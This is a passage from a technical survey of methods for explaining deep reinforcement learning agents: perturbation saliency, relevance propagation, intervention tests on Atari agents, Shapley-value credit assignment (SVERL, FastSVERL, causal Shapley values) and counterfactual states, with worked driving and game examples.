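| Stop line | 1.2, 1, −4 | Brake | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Red light | 2, 1, 3 | Drive on | 0 | 24.5 | 0.28 |

Only the red light changes the decision. Object masking still gives the light a score of 0, because removing it raises the value of driving on but doesn't change the value of braking. The squared change ranks the light first, but it ranks rain above the stop line, even though rain doesn't affect the choice between actions.

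SARFA correctly gives rain 0 but scores the stop line slightly above the light. Removing the light cuts braking's share from 0.73 to 0.24, so $\Delta p$ is 0.49. It also raises driving on from 0.7% to 88% of the share left to the other actions, which makes $D_{KL}$ about 4.05 and $K$ only 0.20. Puri and colleagues intend $K$ to lower the score in such cases. In their chess position, removing a black pawn improves a different bishop move, and they regard the pawn as irrelevant to the move White played. But if the other move became the better one, the pawn would be the reason White did not play it. SARFA is suited to explaining what makes an action good, but it can fail to explain why the agent preferred that action to another.

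### Dividing a score backward through the network

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from an output, such as the score of the chosen action, and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then among those of the next layer down, until it reaches the pixels. Let $R_j$ be the relevance of neuron $j$. Of all the positive contributions that $j$ receives from the layer below, neuron $i$ supplies a share $p_{ij}$, and of all the negative ones a share $n_{ij}$. One of the rules that *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) lists for Atari agents is

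$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = (\alpha\, p_{ij} + \beta\, n_{ij})\, R_j$$

Neuron $i$ adds up the amounts it receives from all the neurons it feeds. Suppose $R_j$ is 6 and three neurons contribute 2, 1 and −1 to neuron $j$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, they receive 4, 2 and 0. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = -1$, they receive 8, 4 and −6. Both sets add up to 6, but only the second shows the evidence against the action.

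A black pixel has the value 0 and contributes nothing, so this rule assigns it no relevance. The same work lists rules for the bottom layers that split relevance equally or in proportion to the squared weights, and these can highlight dark pixels too.

Relevance propagation never alters the frame, so it needs no replacement input, but it also does not test what would happen if part of the frame were different. Sarpong and Commey note that in a common type of network without constant terms, one version of relevance propagation equals the gradient multiplied by the pixel value. They also cite a comparison of six attribution methods in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

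### From a bright patch to a claim that can fail

A perturbation map shows that changing certain pixels changes the network's scores, but researchers often conclude much more from it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them used saliency maps as evidence for a total of 46 claims about agents. In all 46, researchers interpreted a salient region as something the agent was focusing on, and in 40 they also explained its behaviour. Only 3 of the claims came with a further experiment. In one of these experiments, researchers suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized its route, so they placed an extra pellet beside it. The agent did not eat the pellet and continued as it had in training.

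Some of the other claims offered no obvious way to test them, such as one that a submarine-game agent had "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy. Atrey and colleagues propose a fixed form:

*{X} is salient, so the agent has learned {R}, which produces {B}.*

$X$ is a set of things in the scene, $R$ is what the network has learned to represent, and $B$ is behaviour over many steps. For the driving agent, the claim might be that the traffic light is salient, so the agent has learned to recognize a red light, and this makes it brake at red lights wherever they hang. An investigator can test this by moving the light from the left of the road to the right and checking whether the saliency moves with it and the car still brakes.

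The type of change matters. Atrey and colleagues distinguish three kinds by what they alter:

| Intervention | Pixels | State of the game or world | Concept under study | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Changed | Same | Same | Blurring the light in the camera image |
| Semantics-preserving | Changed | Changed | Same | Mirroring the junction, with the light still red |
| Fat-hand | Changed | Changed | Changed unintentionally | Moving the car to test its response to the light's position, which also changes its distance from the light |

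Most saliency methods distort the input into images that the game could never generate. Deleting the most salient pixels to see whether the action changes is a useful check on the map, but it also produces such images. A semantics-preserving change gives the network a frame that the environment could have produced, so it can test whether the agent responds to the concept in the claim. Whether a change preserves the semantics depends on that concept. For example, mirroring the junction leaves the light red, but it would invalidate a test of whether the agent keeps to the correct side of the road.

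### The tunnel, the score and the enemies

Atrey and colleagues applied this test to one agent in each of two games. They used ToyBox, a set of reimplemented Atari games whose state can be edited, and produced gradient, blur and object-masking maps.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Opening a tunnel through the wall lets the ball score quickly behind it. Saliency maps often show a bright patch at the tunnel, and Atrey and colleagues tested whether this means the agent has learned to recognize tunnels and aim at them. They moved the brick pattern sideways with the tunnel intact. The patch dimmed when the tunnel moved left and brightened when it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the left, but the original saliency pattern still did not reappear, so the brightness depended on where the tunnel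 was.

This is evidence against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel. But they measured only saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so the last part of the claim remains unresolved. The agent might still aim at tunnels in one part of the screen.

The second game, Amidar, takes place in a maze that the player has to cover while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's own figure. Because the game is deterministic, the agent might have been using the score to tell how far along a memorized route it was. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and followed 50 samples of each for up to 1,000 steps. The agent's total reward changed in every case, usually because it died early, while the saliency of the score stayed close to its original course. This table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in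 saliency:

| Change to the displayed score | Object masking | Blur | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Frozen | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Counting down from 3,000 | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

The main text calls the object-masking correlations statistically insignificant for all but one change, but the appendix gives p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The correlations are real but weak, since even 0.274 corresponds to less than 8% of the variance.

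Changing the score changed how well the agent performed, so the score did affect its behaviour, and the experiment does not show that the map was wrong to highlight it. But the strength of the saliency was a poor guide to how much a given change would hurt performance, and it did not show what the agent used the score for.

The third claim was that enemies become more salient as they approach, because the agent has learned to spot and avoid nearby ones. With object masking, the link between distance and saliency was close to zero in 1,000 recorded frames. When Atrey and colleagues moved the enemies themselves, the slopes for the five enemies ranged from −0.033 to 0.013, and every p-value was at least 0.47.

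The article's text reports no correlation between enemy distance and saliency for the blur maps, but its appendix lists correlations between −0.19 and −0.32 in the recorded frames, all highly significant. Nearer enemies were more salient in these frames. After the researchers moved the enemies, four of the five correlations were no longer distinguishable from zero, and the other was only −0.126. Most of the original pattern probably arose because distance varied with something else that affected saliency, such as the stage of the game, rather than because distance itself affected it.

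These results refute specific explanations of two agents and show how easily a plausible explanation can be wrong. They do not refute the narrower claim a perturbation map supports, that these pixels affect this network's scores on this frame. The Breakout test also assumes that an agent with a concept of tunnels would give every tunnel similar saliency, but some tunnels may be less useful than others.

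Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to explore an agent's behaviour, not to explain it. Greydanus and colleagues had used them this way with a weak Ms. Pac-Man agent. The map highlighted corridors and not the ghosts, so they examined the rewards and found that the agent received no penalty when a ghost caught it. To check the method, they had also trained agents on frames with added pixels that revealed an expert's next move, and the maps highlighted those pixels. Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, point out that this planted cue was the only case in which Greydanus and colleagues verified a map.

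### Saliency over the course of training

A map of one frame invites a story about that frame. Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, instead add up saliency by object over a fixed set of 50 inputs and track the totals throughout training. Using relevance propagation, they define the total for object $o$ as

$$h(o) = \frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x \in X}\sum_{k \in S} R_k(x)\, R_o^{(k)}(x)$$

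Here $X$ is the set of inputs and $S$ contains the neurons of the last hidden layer that together carry 90% of the relevance. $R_k(x)$ is the relevance of neuron $k$ to the output, and $R_o^{(k)}(x)$ is the relevance it passes down to the object's pixels. Beylier and colleagues call the result "attention", although it is a sum of saliency values. The inputs stay the same, so any change in the totals must come from the network's weights. This answers one common objection to saliency maps, that they only pick out edges and large objects.

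They trained ten agents with each of four algorithms on Breakout, using the same network design. At first, saliency in all the agents moved from the bricks and the score to the ball and the paddle, before the agents began to score noticeably better. Later, the bricks came to account for about 60% of the saliency in agents trained with DQN and QR-DQN, which learn Q-values, and about 20% in those trained with A2C and PPO, which learn a policy directly. QR-DQN agents scored about as well as A2C and PPO agents, so the difference was not visible in the final score.

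Beylier and colleagues then recoloured the bricks. The DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some stages of training, while the A2C and PPO agents lost almost none. Recolouring a similar number of pixels in the score and the wall above had no measurable effect on any of the agents, which shows that they did not fail at just any unfamiliar colour.

An agent that predicts future points needs to know which bricks are left, so high saliency on the bricks is not a fault in itself. But the agent should not need the bricks to be a particular colour. The experiment compared only four algorithms, which differ in many ways, so it cannot establish that greater saliency on the bricks caused the fragility. Beylier and colleagues attribute the fragility partly to the store of past experience from which DQN and QR-DQN learn.

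They also built a version of Pong with a second ball that earned nothing. The agents continued to give it some saliency and sometimes went after it. When an agent could reach only one ball, it usually chose the one with more saliency, even after the researchers swapped the balls' colours.

A third experiment used a simulated arm that presses coloured buttons. The buttons were more salient for agents trained with moving buttons than for agents trained with fixed ones, which suggests that the agents trained with fixed buttons located them by the position of the arm. Moving the buttons in front of an agent trained with fixed ones would test this more directly. The main Breakout and Pong results also held with gradient and blur maps.

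### Editing the game to expose a wrong cue

Editing the game can reveal cues that a map misses, such as the Pong agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle. Greydanus and colleagues had inferred from their map that the agent had overfitted to its opponent, but the map did not show which cue the agent was using.

*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) had already reported signs of this problem, which Delfosse and colleagues later described as previously unknown. Its agents trained against an opponent that always followed the ball, and after about 6,000 training iterations they often won with the full 21 points. They did no better than random play against a person or an opponent that followed the ball only when it was approaching. The paper suggested that the agents were using the opponent's paddle as an additional clue to the ball's position.

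When Delfosse and colleagues hid the opponent, the agent might have failed because it had never seen a frame without a second paddle, not because it needed that paddle to locate the ball. Freezing the opponent after it returns the ball avoids this problem, because everything stays in view and only the correlation between the opponent's position and the ball's is broken.

Delfosse and colleagues also retrained their object-based agents without the opponent in the input. The new agents could play both the ordinary game and the one with the hidden opponent, so the game does not require seeing the opponent. Adding a reward for staying level with the ball also produced agents that did not rely on the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the original agents relied more on the opponent's paddle than on the ball because the game draws the ball with a flicker, which makes it a less reliable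 signal.

Blüml and colleagues extended this kind of test to other games with HackAtari, a collection of more than 200 edits to over 30 Atari games. Most of the edits make the game easier. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a road, one edit stops all the cars. In Kangaroo, another removes the monkeys and falling coconuts. Added difficulty might explain a drop in score on a harder version, but it can't explain a drop on an easier one.

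To check that the edits made the games easier, Blüml and colleagues had about 130 people play one game each, first in its original form and then in an edited one. The players' scores rose in 13 of 15 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist and fell clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, where the edit changed the maze. The agents mostly did worse in the edited games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the pixel-based algorithms, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games. Agents that receive a list of objects and act through a decision tree lost less, under 30% in 9 games. Most changes to the gameplay affected object-based agents, but changes of colour hardly did.

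The comparison with people is not quite even, because participants had 15 minutes on the edited version and could learn as they went, whereas the agents' weights were fixed. A fall in score also doesn't identify the cue an agent was using. An agent that fails when the cars stop may have relied on their movement to time its crossing, may have memorized a sequence of moves, or may react badly to any unfamiliar traffic pattern. In Pong, the decision tree had already identified the opponent's paddle as a likely cue, so Delfosse and colleagues could change only that paddle.

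## Dividing an action and its return among the observed features

Changing one feature at a time can miss a cause when another feature carries the same information, as in the earlier example of a car that brakes if either of its two cameras shows a red light. The Shapley value avoids this problem by measuring what each feature adds to every possible combination of the others. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members.

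### Every order of arrival

A game, in this sense, consists of a set $F$ of $n$ players and a function $v(C)$ that gives the payoff to any group $C$ of them. The Shapley value of player $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

The bracket is the amount that $i$ adds by joining group $C$. The fraction is the probability that exactly the members of $C$ are already there when $i$ arrives, if the players arrive in random order. The Shapley value is therefore a player's average contribution over all orders of arrival.

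In the camera example, the players are the two images and the payoff is the probability of braking. Suppose the light is red half the time. Without either image, the probability is 0.5, and with one or both it is 1. The image added first raises the probability by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets an average of 0.25. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a parliament in which two parties hold 49 seats each and a third holds 2. Any two parties form a majority, so each has a Shapley value of one third.

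The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies four axioms:

- **Efficiency:** the credits add up to the payoff with all players minus the payoff with none.
- **Linearity:** in a weighted sum of two games, a player's credit is the same weighted sum of its credits in each.
- **Symmetry:** two players that add the same amount to every group get the same credit.
- **Nullity:** a player that adds nothing to any group gets 0.

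Sarpong and Commey sketch the proof, which starts with a game whose value is 1 if all members of some group $T$ are present and 0 otherwise. Nullity gives 0 to everyone outside $T$, and symmetry and efficiency give each member $1/|T|$. Every game is a weighted sum of games like this, so linearity determines the shares in all other games. Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, although Beechey and colleagues state that it does. Splitting the total equally among all players satisfies those three but can give a share to a player that contributes nothing.

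The axioms do not specify the payoff when a feature is missing. A policy network needs a complete input, so the investigator has to decide what "unknown" means, and the credit each feature receives depends on that decision.

### Three games at two road junctions

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek introduced SVERL (Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning) in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023). The 2025 version of SVERL defines three games with different payoffs. In each game, the players are the features of one state.

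The earlier example of the car that follows road signs shows how they work. At the first junction, where both routes are equally long, the sign has a right arrow and a distance of 10 miles, and the car turns right. At the second junction, the sign has a left arrow and a distance of 2 miles. Turning left there reaches the destination, and turning right takes the car off the map and ends the episode. Each turn gives a reward of -1 and arriving adds 10, with no discounting, so the expected return is 8 at the first junction and 9 at the second. The car makes half its decisions at each junction.

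In the game for behaviour, the payoff is the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ when the agent knows only the features in $C$:

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\pi(s',a)$$

Here $s_C$ stands for the known values, and $p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)$ is how often the agent is in state $s'$ when it observes them. Treating features as unknown therefore means averaging the policy over all states that share the known features. Beechey and colleagues prove that no other rule based on the known features alone comes closer to the original policy in mean squared error. They decided against retraining the agent without the missing features, because the new agent might behave quite differently. They also decided against filling the gaps with a placeholder, because the agent never learned that it means "missing".

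At the first junction, the car turns right with probability 1. Either the arrow's direction or the distance is enough to identify the junction, so the probability stays at 1 if only one is known. If neither is known, the probability is 0.5, the average over both junctions. Direction adds 0.5 if it is revealed first and nothing if it is revealed second, so its average credit is 0.25. Distance gets the same credit. For continuous actions, such as a braking force, the average action replaces the probability.

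In the game for outcomes, the payoff is the expected return when the agent has to act on partial information. The agent is partly blind only when it visits the state being explained. In every other state it sees everything:

$$\tilde v_s^\pi(C) = \mathbb{E}_\mu[G_t \mid S_t = s], \qquad \mu(s_t,a) = \begin{cases}\tilde\pi_s^a(C) & \text{if } s_t = s\\ \pi(s_t,a) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

At the first junction, a car that observes neither feature turns at random, but both routes are equally long. The return is 8 whichever features the car observes, so both features get 0. At the second junction, a random turn yields 9 half the time and −1 half the time, an average of 4. Observing either feature alone raises the average return to 9, so each gets half the difference, 2.5.

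In the game for predictions, the agent sees everything, and someone else estimates its return from the features in $C$. If $\hat v^\pi(s)$ is the estimate with full information, the payoff is

$$\hat v_s^\pi(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s' \mid s_C)\,\hat v^\pi(s')$$

Without either feature, the estimate is 8.5. Learning that the car is at the first junction lowers it to 8, and learning that it is at the second raises it to 9.

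| Quantity to explain | Both known | Direction only | Distance only | Neither | Credit to each feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of turning right, first junction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Probability of turning left, second junction | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Return, first junction | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Return, second junction | 9 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Predicted return, first junction | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.5 | −0.25 |
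| Predicted return, second junction | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8.5 | 0.25 |

The credit of −0.25 means that a sign showing 10 miles lowers an onlooker's estimate, not that reading the sign harms the car.

### Why a forecast does not explain an outcome

Before SVERL, several research groups explained agents for power grids and traffic signals by applying SHAP, a widely used Shapley value package, to the agent's value function. This approach uses the game for predictions, and Beechey and colleagues use Tic-Tac-Toe to show what it fails to explain.

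In tic-tac-toe, the agent plays X against an opponent that never makes a mistake. The opponent has two marks in a line, and the agent must block the third square or lose. The agent also plays perfectly, so every game ends in a draw and the value function is 0 in every state. Hiding squares from someone predicting the result doesn't change the prediction, so all nine squares get a credit of 0. When credit instead measures how hiding squares from the agent affects the outcome, the two squares with the opponent's marks get the most, because an agent that can't see them may lose by failing to block.

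The opposite error can also occur. In one small grid from the 2023 paper, the best move is always north. The vertical coordinate shows how far away the goal is but doesn't help the agent choose a move. In the bottom row, this coordinate gets a credit of −0.5 for the predicted return and 0 for the actual return.

A feature's credit for the chosen action can also differ from its credit for the outcome, so one can't replace the other. In another grid, the horizontal coordinate raises the probability of the best move more than the vertical one does, yet the two contribute equally to the return. Knowing only the horizontal coordinate also makes the worst move more likely.

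A feature can lower the return. In a simulated taxi that has not yet picked up its passenger, the passenger's destination has a negative credit. If the taxi knows the destination but not where the passenger is waiting, it is more likely to drive to the destination too early. The 2023 paper accidentally swapped the credits for the taxi's two coordinates but still gave a reasonable-sounding explanation of the swapped numbers. Beechey and colleagues corrected this in 2025 and attributed the mistake to looking at only some of the feature combinations.

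The 2023 paper also defines a global version of the game for outcomes, in which the agent loses the same features in every state. This version shows which features the agent most needs over a whole task, whereas the local version shows which matter at one moment. In a grid where the agent goes east from one square and north from all the others, the global credits are 1.43 for the horizontal coordinate and 0.64 for the vertical.

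Averaging local credits over all the states the agent visits does not generally give a global explanation. Beechey and colleagues prove that this average is always 0 for behaviour and predictions, because the credits measure deviations from an average over those same states. For example, each feature's credit for turning right is 0.25 at the first junction and −0.25 at the second. Credits for outcomes need not average 0, and in this example they average 1.25.

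### Codes and mines

In Mastermind, a player guesses a hidden code. After each guess, one clue gives the number of correct letters in the right place and another gives the number in the wrong place. Beechey and colleagues use codes of two letters, each A or B, and allow three guesses. The reward for a wrong guess is −1. They follow one game in which the code is AB.

The agent first guesses AA. The empty bottom row of the board gets large positive credit for this action, because it shows that the game has just begun. The row gets large negative credit for the predicted return, because the agent can expect to do worse at the start than later. The row's credit for the outcome is 0, since every first guess is equally good.

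The clue shows one letter in the right place, which leaves AB and BA. The agent tries BA. The clue gets a large positive credit for both the action and the outcome, because without it the agent might waste a guess on AA or BB. Its credit for the predicted return is negative, because a clue of 0 would have been better, leaving only BB. The second guess leaves only AB possible, and the features of that guess get high credit in all three games.

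The Minesweeper example is close to the limit of exact calculation, with 16 squares, two mines and about 175,000 states. In two successive positions, the same square gets the most credit for both the action and the outcome. In the first position, that square is still unopened, and the agent opens it next. Several squares help locate the first mine, but only the number under this one shows where the second is.

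Some unopened squares with mines under them get negative credit for the outcome. Beechey and colleagues suspected that this is because seeing a square unopened makes the agent more likely to open it. To check, they calculated each square's credit for the probability of opening that same square, and in both positions the unopened squares had positive credits. This supports their explanation, but the check uses the same averaging as the original result, and they did not run an experiment in which they changed what the agent saw and watched what it did.

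### Credit for a number the car never reads

Suppose the car follows the arrow and ignores the distance, so painting a different distance on the sign would never change its route. The game for behaviour still gives distance a credit of 0.25, because a sign showing 10 miles reveals that the car is at the first junction, where it always turns right. Averaging over states that share the known features measures what a feature reveals about the action, even if the feature has no effect on it.

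Another approach is to draw the hidden features from the agent's experience without regard to the known ones, then run the policy on the mixture:

$$\tilde\pi_s^a(C) = \sum_{s'} p^\pi(s')\,\pi\big((s_C,\, s'_{\bar C}),\, a\big)$$

Here $s'_{\bar C}$ is the values of the hidden features in state $s'$. This is the *marginal* version, whereas SVERL uses the *conditional* version. In the marginal version, a car that observes only that the distance is 10 miles gets a right arrow half the time and turns right half the time, just as it does when it observes nothing. Direction then gets a credit of 0.5 for the action, and distance gets 0. For the return at the second junction, direction gets 5 and distance gets 0, instead of 2.5 each.

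In the two-camera example, one agent brakes if either camera shows red, and another looks only at the left camera. The conditional version gives both images 0.25 for both agents, so it does not distinguish the agents. The marginal version gives each image 0.25 for the first agent, but gives the left image 0.5 and the right image 0 for the second.

The disadvantage of the marginal version is that it tests the policy on signs that never occur, such as a left arrow with a distance of 10 miles. A car programmed to read only the arrow would handle such a sign sensibly, but a neural network trained on the two real signs might respond unpredictably, and its response would still count towards the credits.

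Beechey and colleagues prefer the conditional version for this reason. They also argue that neural networks use every input to some extent, so it matters little that the marginal version gives an unused feature exactly 0. But an investigator wants to know how much a network uses each input, and a small credit would be as informative as a zero. Their concern about impossible states is harder to dismiss. Aas, Jullum and Løland raised it for risk-management models and, according to Sarpong and Commey, warned that marginal sampling could give highly correlated features implausibly large credits.

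Janzing and colleagues instead defend the marginal version, arguing that changing one input to an algorithm leaves its other inputs unchanged, as that version assumes. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) similarly argues that conditional averaging adds a causal path from one feature to another that the model does not contain.

*ExplainerPFN* (2026) describes the choice as one between being "true to the model" and "true to the data". *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) defends the conditional version for finding out which features carry information about a prediction, as opposed to what would happen if someone changed them. By that distinction, the marginal version comes closer to a causal explanation of an action, as long as the policy behaves sensibly on the mixed inputs.

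People's preferences are not enough to decide which version to use. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a third version the clearest, although it draws every hidden feature separately and so produces even more impossible inputs.

The game for outcomes is partly causal in either version. The agent acts on its partial information in the real environment or a simulator, so the step from action to return is an intervention, but the step from feature to action depends on how the investigator fills in the unknown features. Beechey and colleagues caution that Shapley values do not reveal causal mechanisms.

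### Adding a causal graph

Both versions ignore how the features affect one another in the world. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, include this by defining the payoff as the model's average output after someone sets the known features to their observed values:

$$v(C) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(X) \mid do(X_C = x_C)\big]$$

The hidden features then respond according to a causal graph. To compare the three versions, Heskes and colleagues use a model that depends only on the second of two correlated features, $f = \beta x_2$. Both features have mean 0, and the mean of $x_2$ given $x_1$ is $\alpha x_1$. The table shows the credit each version gives to $x_1$, which the model does not use.

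| How the features are related | Conditional | Marginal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ |
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| A third variable causes both | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | 0 | 0 |
| Each causes the other | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ | 0 | $\tfrac12\alpha\beta x_1$ |

Only the causal credits depend on the graph. The road sign belongs in the third row, because the junction's location determines both the arrow and the distance. Repainting the distance doesn't change the arrow, so for a car that ignores the distance, the causal credits are 0.5 for the arrow and 0 for the distance, the same as the marginal ones. The earlier braking car, which reads only the distance remaining, belongs in the first row if we assume that the distance travelled determines the distance remaining. The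 causal version then divides the credit equally between the two distances, while the marginal version gives it all to the distance remaining.

Heskes and colleagues illustrate the first row with a model that predicts bicycle rentals from temperature, which depends on the season. Suppose each degree above the yearly average of 10 °C adds 100 rentals, so the prediction for a 13 °C day is 300 above average. The marginal version credits all 300 to the temperature, whatever the season. If the winter average is 4 °C, the causal version gives −300 to the season and +600 to the temperature, since 13 °C is unusually warm for winter. If the autumn average is 15 °C, the causal version gives +250 to the season and +50 to the temperature.

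Each causal credit is the sum of a direct effect and an indirect effect, which comes from how the hidden features respond. The season's credit here is entirely indirect. Marginal credits contain only direct effects.

*Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks* (2023) points out that even a causal Shapley value is not the same as a causal effect. A causal effect compares two settings of one feature, whereas a Shapley value averages over groups in which other features are also set. In the winter example, changing the season from an average one to winter lowers the prediction by 600. The season's credit is only half that because, in one of the two orders, the temperature is already fixed when the season is set, and setting the season then changes nothing.

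Frye and colleagues had proposed counting only the orders in which causes come before their effects. This would give the season the full −600 and the temperature +900. Heskes and colleagues object that the credits can then depend on an arrow that has no effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent, fair binary inputs is 1. When the output is 1, each input gets a credit of 1/4. Adding an arrow of zero strength from the first input to the second changes the credits to 0 and 1/2.

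*Causal versus Marginal Shapley Values for Robotic Lever Manipulation* (2021) applies causal Shapley values to a deep reinforcement learning agent that controls a robot moving a lever. Such applications require a causal graph, which raises the earlier question of whether features observed at the same moment can affect each other.

### Learning the credits instead of calculating them

The number of feature groups doubles with every added feature, so 30 features form more than a billion groups. Each group also requires an average over the agent's states. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) present FastSVERL, which replaces the exact calculation with estimates from two neural networks, one for the payoffs and another for the credits.

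The payoff network receives a state in which an impossible value marks each hidden feature. It learns to reproduce the policy's action probabilities by minimizing

$$L(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,C}\,\big|\pi(s,a) - \hat\pi(s,a \mid C;\beta)\big|^2$$

Different states look identical once some features are hidden, so the network cannot match every target. Its squared error is lowest when it predicts the average target over those states, which is the conditional payoff. For example, the probability of turning right is 1 at one junction and 0 at the other, so the best estimate with both road-sign features hidden is 0.5.

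The credit network estimates all the features' credits at once. It minimizes

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{s,a,C}\,\Big|\tilde\pi_s^a(C) - \tilde\pi_s^a(\emptyset) - \sum_{i \in C}\hat\phi_i(s,a;\theta)\Big|^2$$

Training samples each group $C$ with probability proportional to $(n-1)/\big[\tbinom{n}{|C|}\,|C|\,(n-|C|)\big]$, which favours very small and very large groups. Afterwards, a correction adds the same amount to every credit so that the credits sum to the right total. At the first junction, each feature on its own raises the probability of turning right by 0.5, so the network learns a credit of 0.5 for each. These sum to 1, but the total should be 0.5, so the correction subtracts 0.25 from each.

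The game for predictions works the same way, but the game for outcomes is harder because the return depends on everything that follows. Solving it separately for every state and every group would take far too long. Beechey and Şimşek train a single value network, $V(s \mid s_e, C)$, where $s_e$ is the state being explained. After a step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, the training algorithm reduces

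$$\big|r + \gamma V'(s' \mid s_e, C) - V(s \mid s_e, C)\big|^2$$

where $V'$ is an older copy of the network. The agent collects new experience for this by acting on partial information whenever it reaches $s_e$. A second variant reuses old experience and learns Q-values instead:

$$\big|r + \gamma Q'(s',a' \mid s_e,C) - Q(s,a \mid s_e,C)\big|^2$$

Here the next action $a'$ comes from the partly blind policy, regardless of what the agent actually did next. Beechey and Şimşek prove that the other networks reach the exact values if those networks are flexible enough and training finds the best solution. They have no such proof for the value network, because no such proof exists for deep reinforcement learning in general.

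They measured accuracy in a version of Mastermind with 8 features and 53 states, small enough for exact calculation. Over 20 runs, the mean squared error of the payoffs and credits for outcomes fell below 0.01. Errors in one network carried over to the next. The variant that reused old experience learned faster, but it depends on that experience covering the relevant states.

An investigator may have only data from earlier versions of the agent, which visited different states. Beechey and Şimşek weight each recorded step by $\pi(s_t,a_t)/\pi_t(s_t,a_t)$, the probability of the recorded action under the current policy divided by its probability at the time. In the small Mastermind game, this reduced the error, but not to the level achieved with fresh data. In a small grid, weighting reduced the error only when they rescaled the weights within each batch, and increased it otherwise. The theory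 behind these weights is weak, because if the old policy could take every action the current one takes, the weights in any given state average 1 and in the long run do not change how much that state counts. The improvement must come from the limited sample or from actions that the old policies could not take.

To explain an agent while it is still learning, Beechey and Şimşek updated the explanation networks alongside it. Errors jumped when the agent improved quickly if there were only one or two explanation updates per policy update, but stayed fairly low with 10 or 50.

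Most of the cost comes from the number of states, not the number of features. In a grid with adjustable dimensions, the number of training updates grew roughly as a power of the number of states, while adding features made little difference. In larger versions of Mastermind, with four-letter codes and three possible letters, even the number of states hardly mattered:

| Guesses allowed | Features | States, at least | Updates, payoff network | Updates, credit network |
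|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24 | 43 million | 1.10 million | 0.73 million |
| 5 | 30 | 3.5 billion | 1.29 million | 0.78 million |
| 6 | 36 | 280 billion | 1.18 million | 0.71 million |

A trained agent probably visits only a tiny share of these states. The figures show when the networks for behaviour stopped improving, but not whether the credits they assigned were right, because exact values are infeasible to compute for a problem this large.

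Beechey and Şimşek instead examine one board from the largest game. The first four guesses were AACA, CCCC, CBCC and BCCC, and the agent's next guess is CCCB. Guesses two to four get the most credit and the first gets almost none. However, the first guess is needed to identify the code. Guesses two to four leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB, and the clue to the first guess rules out CCBC by showing a C in the third position. Beechey and Şimşek consider the low credit sensible because they regard the first guess as redundant. The low credit may be an error in the networks or a peculiarity of this agent, but the logic of the game does not support it.

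Beechey and Şimşek also tested training without the payoff network. For each training example, they pick one recorded state that shares the known features and use the policy's output there. In the small Mastermind game, this halved the training time for the behaviour credits and matched the accuracy obtained with exact payoffs. It saved little time for outcomes, where the value network accounts for most of the training time.

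This shortcut requires recorded states with exactly the same feature values. If the features are continuous, such as speed and position, there are usually none. Beechey and Şimşek call continuous states a key unsolved challenge because stored experience covers them too sparsely. They suggest learning a model of which states go together, but have not tested one.

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) compresses Atari frames into 16 numbers with a neural network and divides the action among those numbers using SVERL's conditional payoff. Two frames will rarely agree exactly on even one of the numbers, so the payoff again has to be approximated. Unlike an arrow or a distance, a learned number has no obvious meaning, so if one gets a high credit, someone still has to find out what in the image it responds to.

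## Finding the smallest change in what the agent sees that would change its action

A *counterfactual state* is a state close to the real one in which the agent chooses another action. For a car that braked at a junction, it might be the same junction with a green light. Counterfactual states show what the agent would have had to see to act differently, whereas heat maps and Shapley values only give each part of an observation a number.

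### The nearest state with another action

Suppose the policy $\pi$ chose action $a$ in state $s$, and someone asks why it did not choose $a'$. A counterfactual state is a solution to

$$\min_{s'} \; d(s,s') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \pi(s') = a'$$

where $d$ measures the distance between two states. If the question is only why the agent chose $a$, the condition becomes $\pi(s') \neq a$, and any other action will do.

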